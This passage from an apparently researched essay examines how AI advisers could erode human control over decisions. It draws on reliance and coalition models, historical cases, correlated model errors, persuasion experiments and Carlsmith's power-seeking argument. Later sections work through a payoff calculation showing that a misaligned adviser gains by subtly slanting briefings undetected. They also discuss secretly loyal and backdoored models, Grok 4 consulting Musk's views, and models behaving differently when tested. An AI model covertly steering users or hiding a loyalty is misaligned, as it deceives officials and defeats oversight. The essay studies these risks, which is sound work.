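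People without a chatbot got about 46 per cent of the answers right. People with one got 71 per cent right when the chatbot was right and about 31 per cent when it was wrong. These scores allow a rough test of Oberman's assumption. If people either copied the chatbot or answered for themselves, their score with wrong advice should be (1 − *ε*) × 46 per cent, which gives an *ε* of about 0.33. Their score with right advice should be 46 per cent plus *ε* × 54 per cent, which gives an *ε* of about 0.46. The higher figure for right advice could mean that some people judged the advice they read.

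Another explanation is that people consulted the chatbot on the problems they found hardest. A single *ε* of 0.4 fits both scores if they would have got only about 38 per cent of those problems right on their own. So this test does not rule out the simple model, though the model may still be wrong.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports another experiment, in which the AI answered the questions wrongly almost every time. People with access to its advice were still less willing to admit that they did not know, even when they could earn money for accuracy. The AI was so often wrong that its reliability can't explain their deference. But Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly. People may notice a poor argument more easily than a false answer to a question they cannot check.

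### Deference in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Claude rated each conversation so that nobody had to read private messages. The ratings covered whether a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to hand over decisions that depended on their values.

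Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those on software, which accounted for around 40 per cent of use. These figures are approximate because they rely on Claude's ratings, which came within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a scale with only four levels.

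In the moderate and severe cases, users usually asked for the verdict or script themselves and seldom argued with it. Some asked what to write to a partner, sent Claude's words unchanged and came back for the next message. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a decision may never return to tell the chatbot.

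Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe risks. They rated conversations well below average, however, when they had already acted on the advice and shown signs such as regret. This fits Oberman's assumption that people who defer give higher ratings, but it doesn't show that deferring causes the higher ratings. People who like Claude may both defer to it more and rate it more generously.

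The proportion of user-rated conversations that were risky also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose even within the topics where such risks were most common, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain all of it. But the mix of people who left ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The researchers could not link conversations from the same person, so they could not tell whether any individual's reliance grew.

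Sharma and colleagues also define the loss differently from Oberman, who counts deference as a loss of power even when the advice is good. They count deference as disempowering only when it distorts a person's beliefs, values or actions. By their definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation has lost nothing that matters. Oberman's measure is better suited to an adviser that might change, while theirs is better suited to finding people whom advice is already harming.

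### Groups that decide together

Committees, boards and parliaments make many important decisions. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to describe how people could lose control of these decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a decision whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

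They propose three measures: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. A small invented example shows why the last is needed. A committee of five awards grants by majority vote, so any three members form a minimal coalition, and there are ten ways to choose three from five. The chair then gives seats to AI systems one at a time:

| Members | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI systems only |
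|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 people, 1 AI system | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Once the third AI system arrives, the AI systems can make decisions by themselves and the people no longer can. Only the composition of the minimal coalitions shows this change, because there are always ten of them, each with three members.

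Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement, meaning that AI systems gain a say. People can also lose control through disenfranchisement, when fewer of them take part. If the committee dropped two of its five human members without replacing them, any two of the remaining three could decide every grant. The winning coalitions would still be entirely human, but they would be smaller, and there would be three instead of ten.

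The third mechanism, control of the agenda, is the only one of the three that needs no more than advice. Suppose the committee keeps its five human members, but an AI system first reduces 40 applications to a shortlist of three. Any three members can still choose among the finalists, but no coalition can fund any of the other 37 unless the committee can reopen the list. An auditor who looked only at the votes would see no change. Boudreaux explains in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that this mechanism would be practically invisible, because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded. To measure it, the auditor would need the full list of applications, and less clearly defined decisions may have no equivalent list.

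In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. In the example, this happens if the three AI systems are copies of one model that always vote together, since they then win every vote regardless of how the two people vote. If there were instead two such copies and three people, the copies would need only one person's vote to win, and the people could outvote them only by all agreeing.

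A single minimal coalition does not always indicate AI control. A mayor who decides everything alone forms one, and so does a human committee that acts only when all its members agree. The end state shows that power has become concentrated, but someone must still check who holds it.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave an end state that AI systems controlled. The systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be expensive. The first reason doesn't apply to purely advisory systems, because they can't make or block decisions, but the other two could still apply. The Pentagon removed Claude in about seven months, but replaced it with other AI models.

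Boudreaux suggests checking whether an institution is moving in this direction by tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. He emphasises trends because each act of delegation may be reasonable by itself. But people would also override the AI less often if its advice improved.

### Where the two models meet

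Moon and Boudreaux model which coalitions can settle a decision, but not how each member decides how to vote. In their model, five people who all vote as an AI adviser recommends form the same ten human coalitions as five who never consult it. Oberman models how one person's reliance changes, without including the effect of colleagues.

A simple calculation that combines the two models shows when a committee protects its members from bad advice. Suppose an AI adviser recommends a grant that all five human members would reject without the advice. Each member follows the advice with probability *ε*, independently of the others, and the grant needs three votes. At an *ε* of 0.2, the committee approves the grant about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a single member deciding alone. At 0.47, where Oberman's adviser stops building reliance, the committee approves it 44 per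 cent of the time, so most of the protection is gone. At 0.8, the committee approves it 94 per cent of the time and does worse than a single member would.

The protection at low reliance depends on the members making different mistakes. If they all use the same assistant and find the same grants too hard to judge, they will tend to defer to it on the same grants. If they always defer together, a committee with an *ε* of 0.2 approves the bad grant 20 per cent of the time, as often as one member would.

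## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In Oberman's model, an adviser's control comes from the habits of the person it advises. In the seven cases, rules, rival advisers and office routines mattered at least as much.

| Case | Pathway it shows best | How far decisions moved | Who could direct the movement | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian mayors | Agenda-setting, in a mild form | About 10 points more of the mayors who attended sent tax reminders | Researchers, by choosing which policy to present | None |
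| American cities | Institutional embedding, mostly by its absence | Cities adopted 27% of the tested messages | The consultancy and city staff, by choosing what to test | None |
| SAGE | Agenda-setting | Unknown | Partly the officials who set its questions, and Vallance and Whitty | Possible blame, but no formal penalty |
| Credit ratings | Institutional embedding | One notch from a newly recognised agency cut borrowing costs by 0.39 points | The agencies, and the regulators who wrote ratings into rules | An Act of Congress, which removed only some of the rules |
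| Risk scores | Delegation, and its limits | Agreement with the advice rose by 5.6 points in Dane County | Whoever set the thresholds for each recommendation | Little |
| Government chatbots | Agenda-setting | Unknown | Possibly the developer, or the official who writes the prompt | Low for Redbox, untested for chatbots in general |
| Claude in the US military | Dependence | Unknown | Anthropic, through training and contract terms, but not in particular operations | About seven months to change supplier, untested for AI in general |

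Credit ratings are the only case that clearly passes all three tests for power. They changed what investors did, the agencies could direct them, and regulators found them hard to withdraw. Claude was also hard to withdraw, but outsiders don't know which decisions it changed.

Most of the good measurements come from cases where the adviser was weak, partly because of how researchers measure the effect. They compared mayors and bail cases that got the advice with ones that didn't. That comparison is impossible once everyone consults an adviser about everything, so "unknown" in the table could mean a large effect.

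### Where advice became hard to refuse

Advice is hardest to refuse when a rule attaches consequences to it, because the rule binds even people who disagree with the advice. A fund manager who thought a downgrade was wrong might still have had to sell the bond.

People also find advice hard to refuse when nobody else can answer the question. Until late April 2020, Northern Ireland had no group to interpret SAGE's papers for its ministers. Hallett found that the group could not be set up until one scientific adviser, Ian Young, returned from sick leave. Young and the chief medical officer, Michael McBride, had a great deal of control over the advice ministers received, and hardly anyone in government knew enough to challenge them. Any two people in those posts would probably have had the same control, because a small administration has few experts.

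Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, could not question SAGE's members directly, so she asked for a Scottish advisory group. She found the group reliable, but it often struggled to reach senior decision-makers, and a second source of advice helps only if the people deciding hear from it.

Fear of blame can make people accept advice they know is wrong. Niu retells a story about Zhao Gao, a chancellor at the Qin court, who presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, and he later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. The officials could all see the animal, so better information would not have helped them. Niu suggests that in a modern office, the penalty for disagreeing is more likely to be a damaged reputation or being seen as obstructive.

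Fear of blame is less dependable than a rule at getting people to follow advice, because the decision that risks blame can change. After a released defendant commits a notorious crime, a judge may see detention as the safer choice, whatever the system advises.

Someone who wants to go against advice also needs a reason to trust her own judgement. One in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city did better than the algorithm, but finding this out took a study of nearly 38,000 cases. An official whose department has no record of decisions made without a chatbot cannot show that she is one of the people who should override it. This condition is based more on reasoning than on data, since none of the studies compared offices that kept such records with offices that did not.

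### Where people ignored advice

American cities mostly ignored good results that did not fit an existing routine. Individual employees can be part of such a routine. DellaVigna and colleagues found that cities adopted 33 per cent of the tested messages if the employee who had worked on the trial was still there, and 19 per cent if that person had left. They also cite a study of trials funded by the US aid agency, in which innovations spread more if they were distributed through established channels.

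Confident decision-makers also resist advice, whether it is good or bad. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants with an adviser first said how much of the £97 they would give away, and that figure strongly predicted what they gave after the conversation. The participants were presumably right to be confident about their own wishes, whereas many of the bail judges were confident about things that predicted very little.

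When advisers compete, a decision-maker who dislikes one recommendation can choose another. Johnson met Vallance, Whitty and Edmunds alongside the dissenting scientists on 20 September 2020, according to the attendance list in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *COVID-19 Small Group Scientific Discussion* (2023). The next day SAGE advised that infections might be doubling every seven days and that only a package of measures would reverse the rise (*SAGE 58 minutes*, 2020). Johnson repeatedly changed his mind over the following weeks, according to the Inquiry's text in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). The competing advice made it easier for him to refuse SAGE's advice but did not help him decide.

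None of these conditions helps much when a rule requires people to act on the advice. Under Basel II's standardized approach, a bank had to hold capital based on a borrower's credit rating, even if its own analysts were excellent.

### Whether the pathways form a sequence

The four pathways could be stages of one process. An adviser selects what the decision-maker sees, she gets used to approving its drafts, she loses the ability to work without it, and her office writes the arrangement into its rules.

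Niu traces ministerial power to the danger of dissent under the Qin, control of messages under the Tang, and control of drafting under the Ming. An AI system can find the documents, rank them and draft the decision, so it may combine powers that the imperial courts divided among several people.

Claude's use in the US military fits the sequence best. The military first came to rely on Claude, then had difficulty removing it. Finally, AI use became mandatory in some offices.

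Credit ratings do not fit a sequence in which dependence comes before embedding. Investors had bought ratings voluntarily for decades, but the 1975 rule applied to every broker-dealer, including any that preferred its own analysis and so did not yet depend on ratings. In Kentucky, the law required judges to consider the scores from the start, and judges then followed the recommendations less over time. SAGE influenced the agenda for months, but ministers kept making the decisions and could still refuse its advice.

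A single rule can give an AI adviser control even if people haven't relied on it for long, and people may use an adviser for years without it gaining any control. The pathways are therefore better understood as separate causes that can strengthen one another.

### How far AI advisers resemble human ones

Lessons from human advisers apply best to AI when they are about the person taking the advice. An overloaded minister has no more time to check a chatbot's briefing than a civil servant's. Lessons that depend on the adviser's own motives are less certain to apply.

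A human adviser usually has a career to protect. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue that a person who relies on a doctor or lawyer can hold someone to account, whereas a language model has no professional responsibility or liability. This contrast is real but not absolute, since rating agencies employed human analysts and still avoided liability for the ratings in bond documents, and customers can sue the company behind a model.

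*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong whose chatbot praised his poems, offered him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and told him where to meet an agent. The chatbot had invented theoffer and the meeting. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. Police could arrest a human who committed the same fraud, though a human would seldom leave such a complete record.

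AI also produces advice much faster than people do. In the donation experiment, ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while human advisers wrote 65 and took a minute longer. The person who asked may still be able to check the advice. Redbox's users each sent about five messages a week, so spending ten minutes checking each answer would have taken each user about 50 minutes a week. At the same rate, a central team would have needed 5,000 hours a week to check all 30,000 answers.

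In other ways, an AI adviser is easier to examine than a human one. Loi could ask a model to rate the same argument under different names in separate conversations, but a chief scientific adviser would remember reading it. An office can also try a new model on last year's questions before adopting it.

Such tests can mislead, however, because a model may advise users differently from how it answers when tested alone. When the researchers in the donation experiment asked ChatGPT directly how it would split the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation with participants, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The researchers attribute this to the model accommodating each user's point of view.

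Scale is probably the largest difference. A single model can advise thousands of offices at once, so a mistake can reach all of them on the same day. Human advice can be concentrated too, as it was when three agencies rated most bonds. According to Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, whether AI produces a "monoculture of advice" depends on how many companies supply the models, how similar their answers are, how varied people's prompts are, and how often people act on the advice.

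### How alike different models' answers are

Two departments that buy models from different companies may not get independent opinions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people's mistakes might also coincide more often than chance predicts. But the more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

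Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms with the same job description, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If every firm ranked applicants at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would be 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3 per cent. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. Some of them were presumably unsuitable for the job, so shared mistakes explain only part of the gap.

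Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, studied forecasts by three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 questions whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. If the errors of three equally good advisers have a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts is as useful as averaging this many independent ones:

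*independent advisers* = 3 / (1 + 2*r*).

At a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent advisers. Three people are equivalent to about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of human forecasters according to research that Spiro cites.

The figure for the models probably overstates how much bias they share. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular belief about the world.

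People who consult several models may not account for this overlap. In every task in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants became more confident after consulting panels of three AI advisers.

Officials often ask open questions, for which similarity is harder to measure. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that more than 70 models gave very similar answers to such questions. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that any two answers to the same question will look alike to software that compares their meaning. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still met the original study's threshold for similarity. Pairs from the original study met that threshold two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of the similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked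 15 models for a metaphor about time, about 80 per cent of the answers compared it to a river.

They also pointed out that the original study had no human answers for comparison. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that did compare models with people on creative tasks, and found that models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that nobody can say models agree "too much" without first deciding how much agreement to expect.

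*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured similarity in the content of models' answers separately from similarity in their wording. On its scale, 1 means that two models' answers differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they differ as much as randomly paired answers to any of the questions. The 18 models averaged 0.81 for the content of individual sentences but 0.34 for shared wording. Two departments could therefore receive much the same points in different words and mistake them for independent support.

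Between 2024 and 2026, successive models repeated themselves more, but different models became less alike on most of the measures that changed significantly. Sixteen of the 18 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the results may not hold for the commercial products that most officials use.

### Whether users' decisions become more alike

Similar answers make people's decisions more alike only if people act on them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite experiments in which writers who used AI individually produced better or more original work, but as a group produced less varied work. These experiments concern ideas and stories, where a writer can easily adopt a suggestion and has little reason to refuse it.

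The broadest evidence about decisions comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people tasks drawn from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot flattered them and raised 63 per cent more arguments for their side than against it. Even so, among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

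Some of this convergence was an improvement, because people also became more accurate on tasks with a right answer. But decisions converged about as much on tasks that depended on personal values, where it is much less clear that people should become more alike. The result also complicates AlgorithmWatch's example of the two politicians, because offices that receive flattering and opposite replies might still move closer together if they learn something from the replies and discount the flattery. However, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made small decisions for themselves and did not have to please a minister.

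Other studies found that chatbots influenced individuals but found no convergence across a group. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who had discussed a dilemma with a chatbot used some of its language when they later wrote advice themselves. But the researchers detected no greater similarity in the advice of people who had used the same company's chatbot.

Spiro looked for signs that AI had influenced forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website. The study used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but movement towards the true outcome could explain the shift. The study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer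 to them.

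## What the evidence means for theories of power-seeking AI

As far as anyone knows, no AI system in the seven cases tried to gain power. Advisers gained control mostly because busy people approved what they proposed, or because rules attached consequences to their advice. The best-known argument that AI could take control from humanity concerns systems that try to gain power, a danger that supporters of advice-only AI hoped to avoid.

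### The standard argument

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives one of the most careful versions of the argument, which starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal. A system that plans towards a large goal can do more with money, computers and influence, and can do nothing once people switch it off. It therefore has a reason to gain and keep power, even if nobody gave it that aim and it does not value power for its own sake.

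Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some task that brings power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and model the world accurately enough to predict what gaining power would let them do. The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070.

| Premise | Effect of restricting AI to advice |
|---|---|
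| 1. People can afford to build such systems | None, unless designers also remove the planning |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | Weaker incentives, if advice is enough for most purposes |
| 3. Systems that never seek power are much harder to build than ones that merely look safe | None |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do great damage (over $1 trillion in total) | Fewer ways to seek power, all of them through people |
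| 5. Humanity permanently loses control | Harder, because people must carry out each step |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | None |

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the probabilities. He gave the first premise 65 per cent and the whole argument about 5 per cent, and later raised the overall figure to more than 10 per cent. He describes these figures as rough and unstable.

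Restricting a system to advice limits what it can do but does not stop it from planning. Carlsmith says that a system that can only answer questions may still count as an agent. Planning could even improve its answers, because the system has to decide which data to examine and which lines of reasoning to follow. A system that writes a business plan on request is an agent if it chooses what to write in order to bring about something it wants, but not merely because it writes the plan.

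Restricting an AI system to advice also relies on the person who receives the advice. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's job with several systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, and others check that they are legal and divide them into tasks. Together the systems pursue the company's long-term earnings, though no single one does. Carlsmith notes that giving one of these jobs to a person as a safeguard may make no difference if that person does not meaningfully constrain the other systems. A manager who approves every recommendation without checking it does not constrain the AI adviser, so the two may together behave much like an agent.

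People also slow a system down, which gives companies a reason to remove them. Carlsmith quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who used Karnofsky's example of Google Maps to argue against him. Branwen argued that drivers do not really want good directions, because "we want to be at our destination without doing any driving". If that is true of most uses of AI, advice-only systems, however safe, will lose customers to agents.

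### An adviser with aims of its own

Even if an AI adviser does want something that its users do not, it may not seek power. In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that people often conclude too quickly that a system will seek power just because power would be useful to it. The system would also have to compare its best way of seeking power with its best alternative, and consider what would happen if it failed.

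A simple version of this comparison uses four quantities. Honest advice is worth *N* to the adviser. Steering its users is worth *S* if it works and *F* if they catch it, and it works with probability *p*. The adviser gains by steering if

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*.

In an example with invented numbers, honest advice is worth 10 to an AI adviser. An attempt to take over a ministry would be worth 100 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, because the ministry would then remove the adviser. With a 1 per cent chance of success, the attempt is worth only 1 on average, so honest advice is better. Slightly slanting one briefing might be worth 12 if nobody noticed and 9 if somebody did, since officials would probably treat it as an ordinary mistake. If the slant goes unnoticed 90 per cent of the time, it is worth 11.7 on average, so the adviser gains more by slanting the briefing than by giving honest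 advice.

An adviser with aims of its own may therefore have more reason to make many small changes than to make one dramatic attempt to gain power. The calculation leaves out any aversion to deceiving people, which Carlsmith calls inhibition and which developers try to train into their models. The adviser must also care about consequences far enough ahead for its influence to further its aims, just as the adviser in Oberman's reliance model must be patient. Many useful tasks do not require an AI to care about consequences that far ahead.

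Carlsmith thinks the classic argument avoids these complications by imagining an AI that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Failure is a small risk for such a system, but it is usually a serious one for an adviser that works only through people who can replace it.

### Secretly loyal advisers

An adviser's aims could also come from a person. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a model secretly loyal if it advances a particular actor's interests without its users, operators or auditors knowing. The actor could be, for example, a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model.

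In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe a secretly loyal model as one that looks for opportunities to help its master in whatever work it is doing, without needing a trigger such as a particular phrase. They distinguish secret loyalty from a general political bias, which they expect ordinary tests to detect fairly easily, and from a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it meets a trigger. They cite research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to create a backdoor in models of several sizes, all small by current standards.

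Grok 4 is probably the nearest thing to a known case of secret loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that in July 2025 people found Grok 4 consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk's company, xAI, said that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Lamerton and Roger deliberately trained small models to favour a chosen actor under specific conditions. Auditors who could examine only behaviour could not tell these models from normal ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

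Nobody has shown that a model can work out for itself how best to advance the interests of someone it secretly serves over a long period. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation to do so. However, models are becoming more aware of their situation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues) cites several studies in which models recognised that they were being tested, and some in which they changed their behaviour as a result.

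A disloyal adviser would not need much cunning to affect a government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that when an official asks a chatbot for policy options, one of them has to come first. The chatbot's first draft may also influence the final memo, even if the official revises it heavily. In early March 2020, ministers had too little analysis of a lockdown, which shows how much such choices can matter even when nobody is trying to steer ministers.

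Suppose a model secretly serves someone other than its users and changes 2 per cent of close decisions in that party's favour. In an office that makes 50 such decisions a year, one would change, and the office could not distinguish this from chance. If 1,000 such offices used the model, 1,000 decisions would change each year. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how small groups could use AI to seize power, compares a secretly loyal AI to a human spy, but notes that a few compromised systems could supply an entire workforce.

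Disloyalty does not require a conspiracy either. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that companies may steer AI agents to favour the companies' interests over users'. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest once borrowers began paying them, and regulators still wrote ratings into their rules even though the conflict was well known.

### How well AI can change people's minds

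An adviser that cannot hide an option may have to argue against it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI persuades better than skilled people. Online participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those of people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

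| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, had been paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect higher than the AI's average.

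The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People who read more false claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had lied.

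In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that everyone had agreed to take part in paid text conversations, and that the persuaders were strangers. People might respond differently to an adviser they have known for years.

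### Eight weeks of covert argument

Hackenburg and colleagues required participants to discuss the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot much like popular commercial ones and recruited 3,160 voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it.

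For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each participant's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used a normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts were equivalent to 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The broader measure, reported in standard deviations, gives somewhat better evidence of a small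 effect.

The covert chatbot seldom had an opportunity. It raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in its group never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to encourage it. Being in that group raised the chance of seeing at least one of the planned arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this figure gives the effect on the people it reached:

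0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07.

That is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A short remark in a conversation about something else is probably less persuasive than a long discussion. The covert chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in conversations where it raised the subject, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing may also exaggerate the difference. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, it would fall to about 0.05. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies, and the covert effect would presumably fade too once the arguments stopped.

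Users partly noticed what was happening. The covert group was slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. In the calculation above, this means a company that was caught would lose some customers. But the researchers deliberately kept the instruction mild and did not train the model to persuade, so a determined company might shift opinions further. On the other hand, few Americans have firm views on basic income, so their opinions on it are probably easier to change than their opinions on more familiar topics.

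### What this means for officials

Neither study tested officials who had staff, rivals and responsibility for the result. Boris Johnson heard competing advice in September 2020, while the participants in these experiments heard one side and had little at stake. Officials may also know the subject better than the participants did, but the AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among better-informed participants (5.4 points) than among less-informed ones (7.0 points).

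A covert adviser in a government office, however, would not have to wait for an opportunity, because an official who asks for a briefing on basic income has already raised the subject. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and the difference was 0.10 three weeks later. The effect was smaller than that of the open conversation about basic income, but several times that of the eight weeks of covert remarks.

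Changing an official's opinion may not change a policy. Staff in American cities often accepted the results of successful trials of new letters but still didn't adopt the letters. A disloyal adviser would probably do better to influence which options an office considers, or to revise a document the office was going to send anyway. The persuasion experiments didn't measure either approach.

### An adviser with no aims

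If much of the danger comes from an AI adviser's own goals, designers could try to build one that has none. Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero is developing Scientist AI for this purpose. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, compares the system to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict that an apple will fall but have no preference about whether it does.

A model trained on ordinary text may learn to imitate human aims along with human knowledge, and may treat false statements as true. LawZero therefore plans to begin by attaching a source to each claim in the training data. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth" is true, and the model can learn from it without treating his claim as true.

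The training process must also ignore the consequences of the model's answers, which LawZero calls consequence invariance. Many chatbots learn from people's approval, but Scientist AI would learn only from how well its probabilities fit the data. It would begin with random settings, which are very unlikely to contain a coherent goal, and its training would not reward it for acquiring one. Bengio and colleagues call the result a disinterested predictor, which could predict that a person will lie to get what he wants without itself lying to get anything.

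Besides restricting the training calculations, Bengio and colleagues want to prevent the results of using one predictor from influencing the choice of the next. A company that kept whichever version its customers renewed most often would break this rule, even if it had trained every version correctly. Over several generations, the company might select for predictors that people found hard to give up.

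### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a disinterested predictor has a problem when people act on its forecasts, because more than one forecast can be accurate. Suppose a regulator publishes its estimate of the chance that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If the published figure is 10 per cent, few customers worry, and the chance really is 10 per cent. If it is 60 per cent, many more worry, and the chance really is 60 per cent. Either forecast would be accurate, so a predictor that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one. A predictor with any other preference could publish the forecast that favours the outcome it wants and still be honest.

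LawZero's answer draws on earlier research on oracles, including Armstrong and O'Rorke's. During training, people would ask the system only conditional questions, such as how likely the withdrawals would be if it answered 10 per cent or 60 per cent. The system could then learn how its answers affect the world without learning to favour any of those effects. Fornasiere and colleagues admit that making sure the system answers such questions accurately "remains an open problem".

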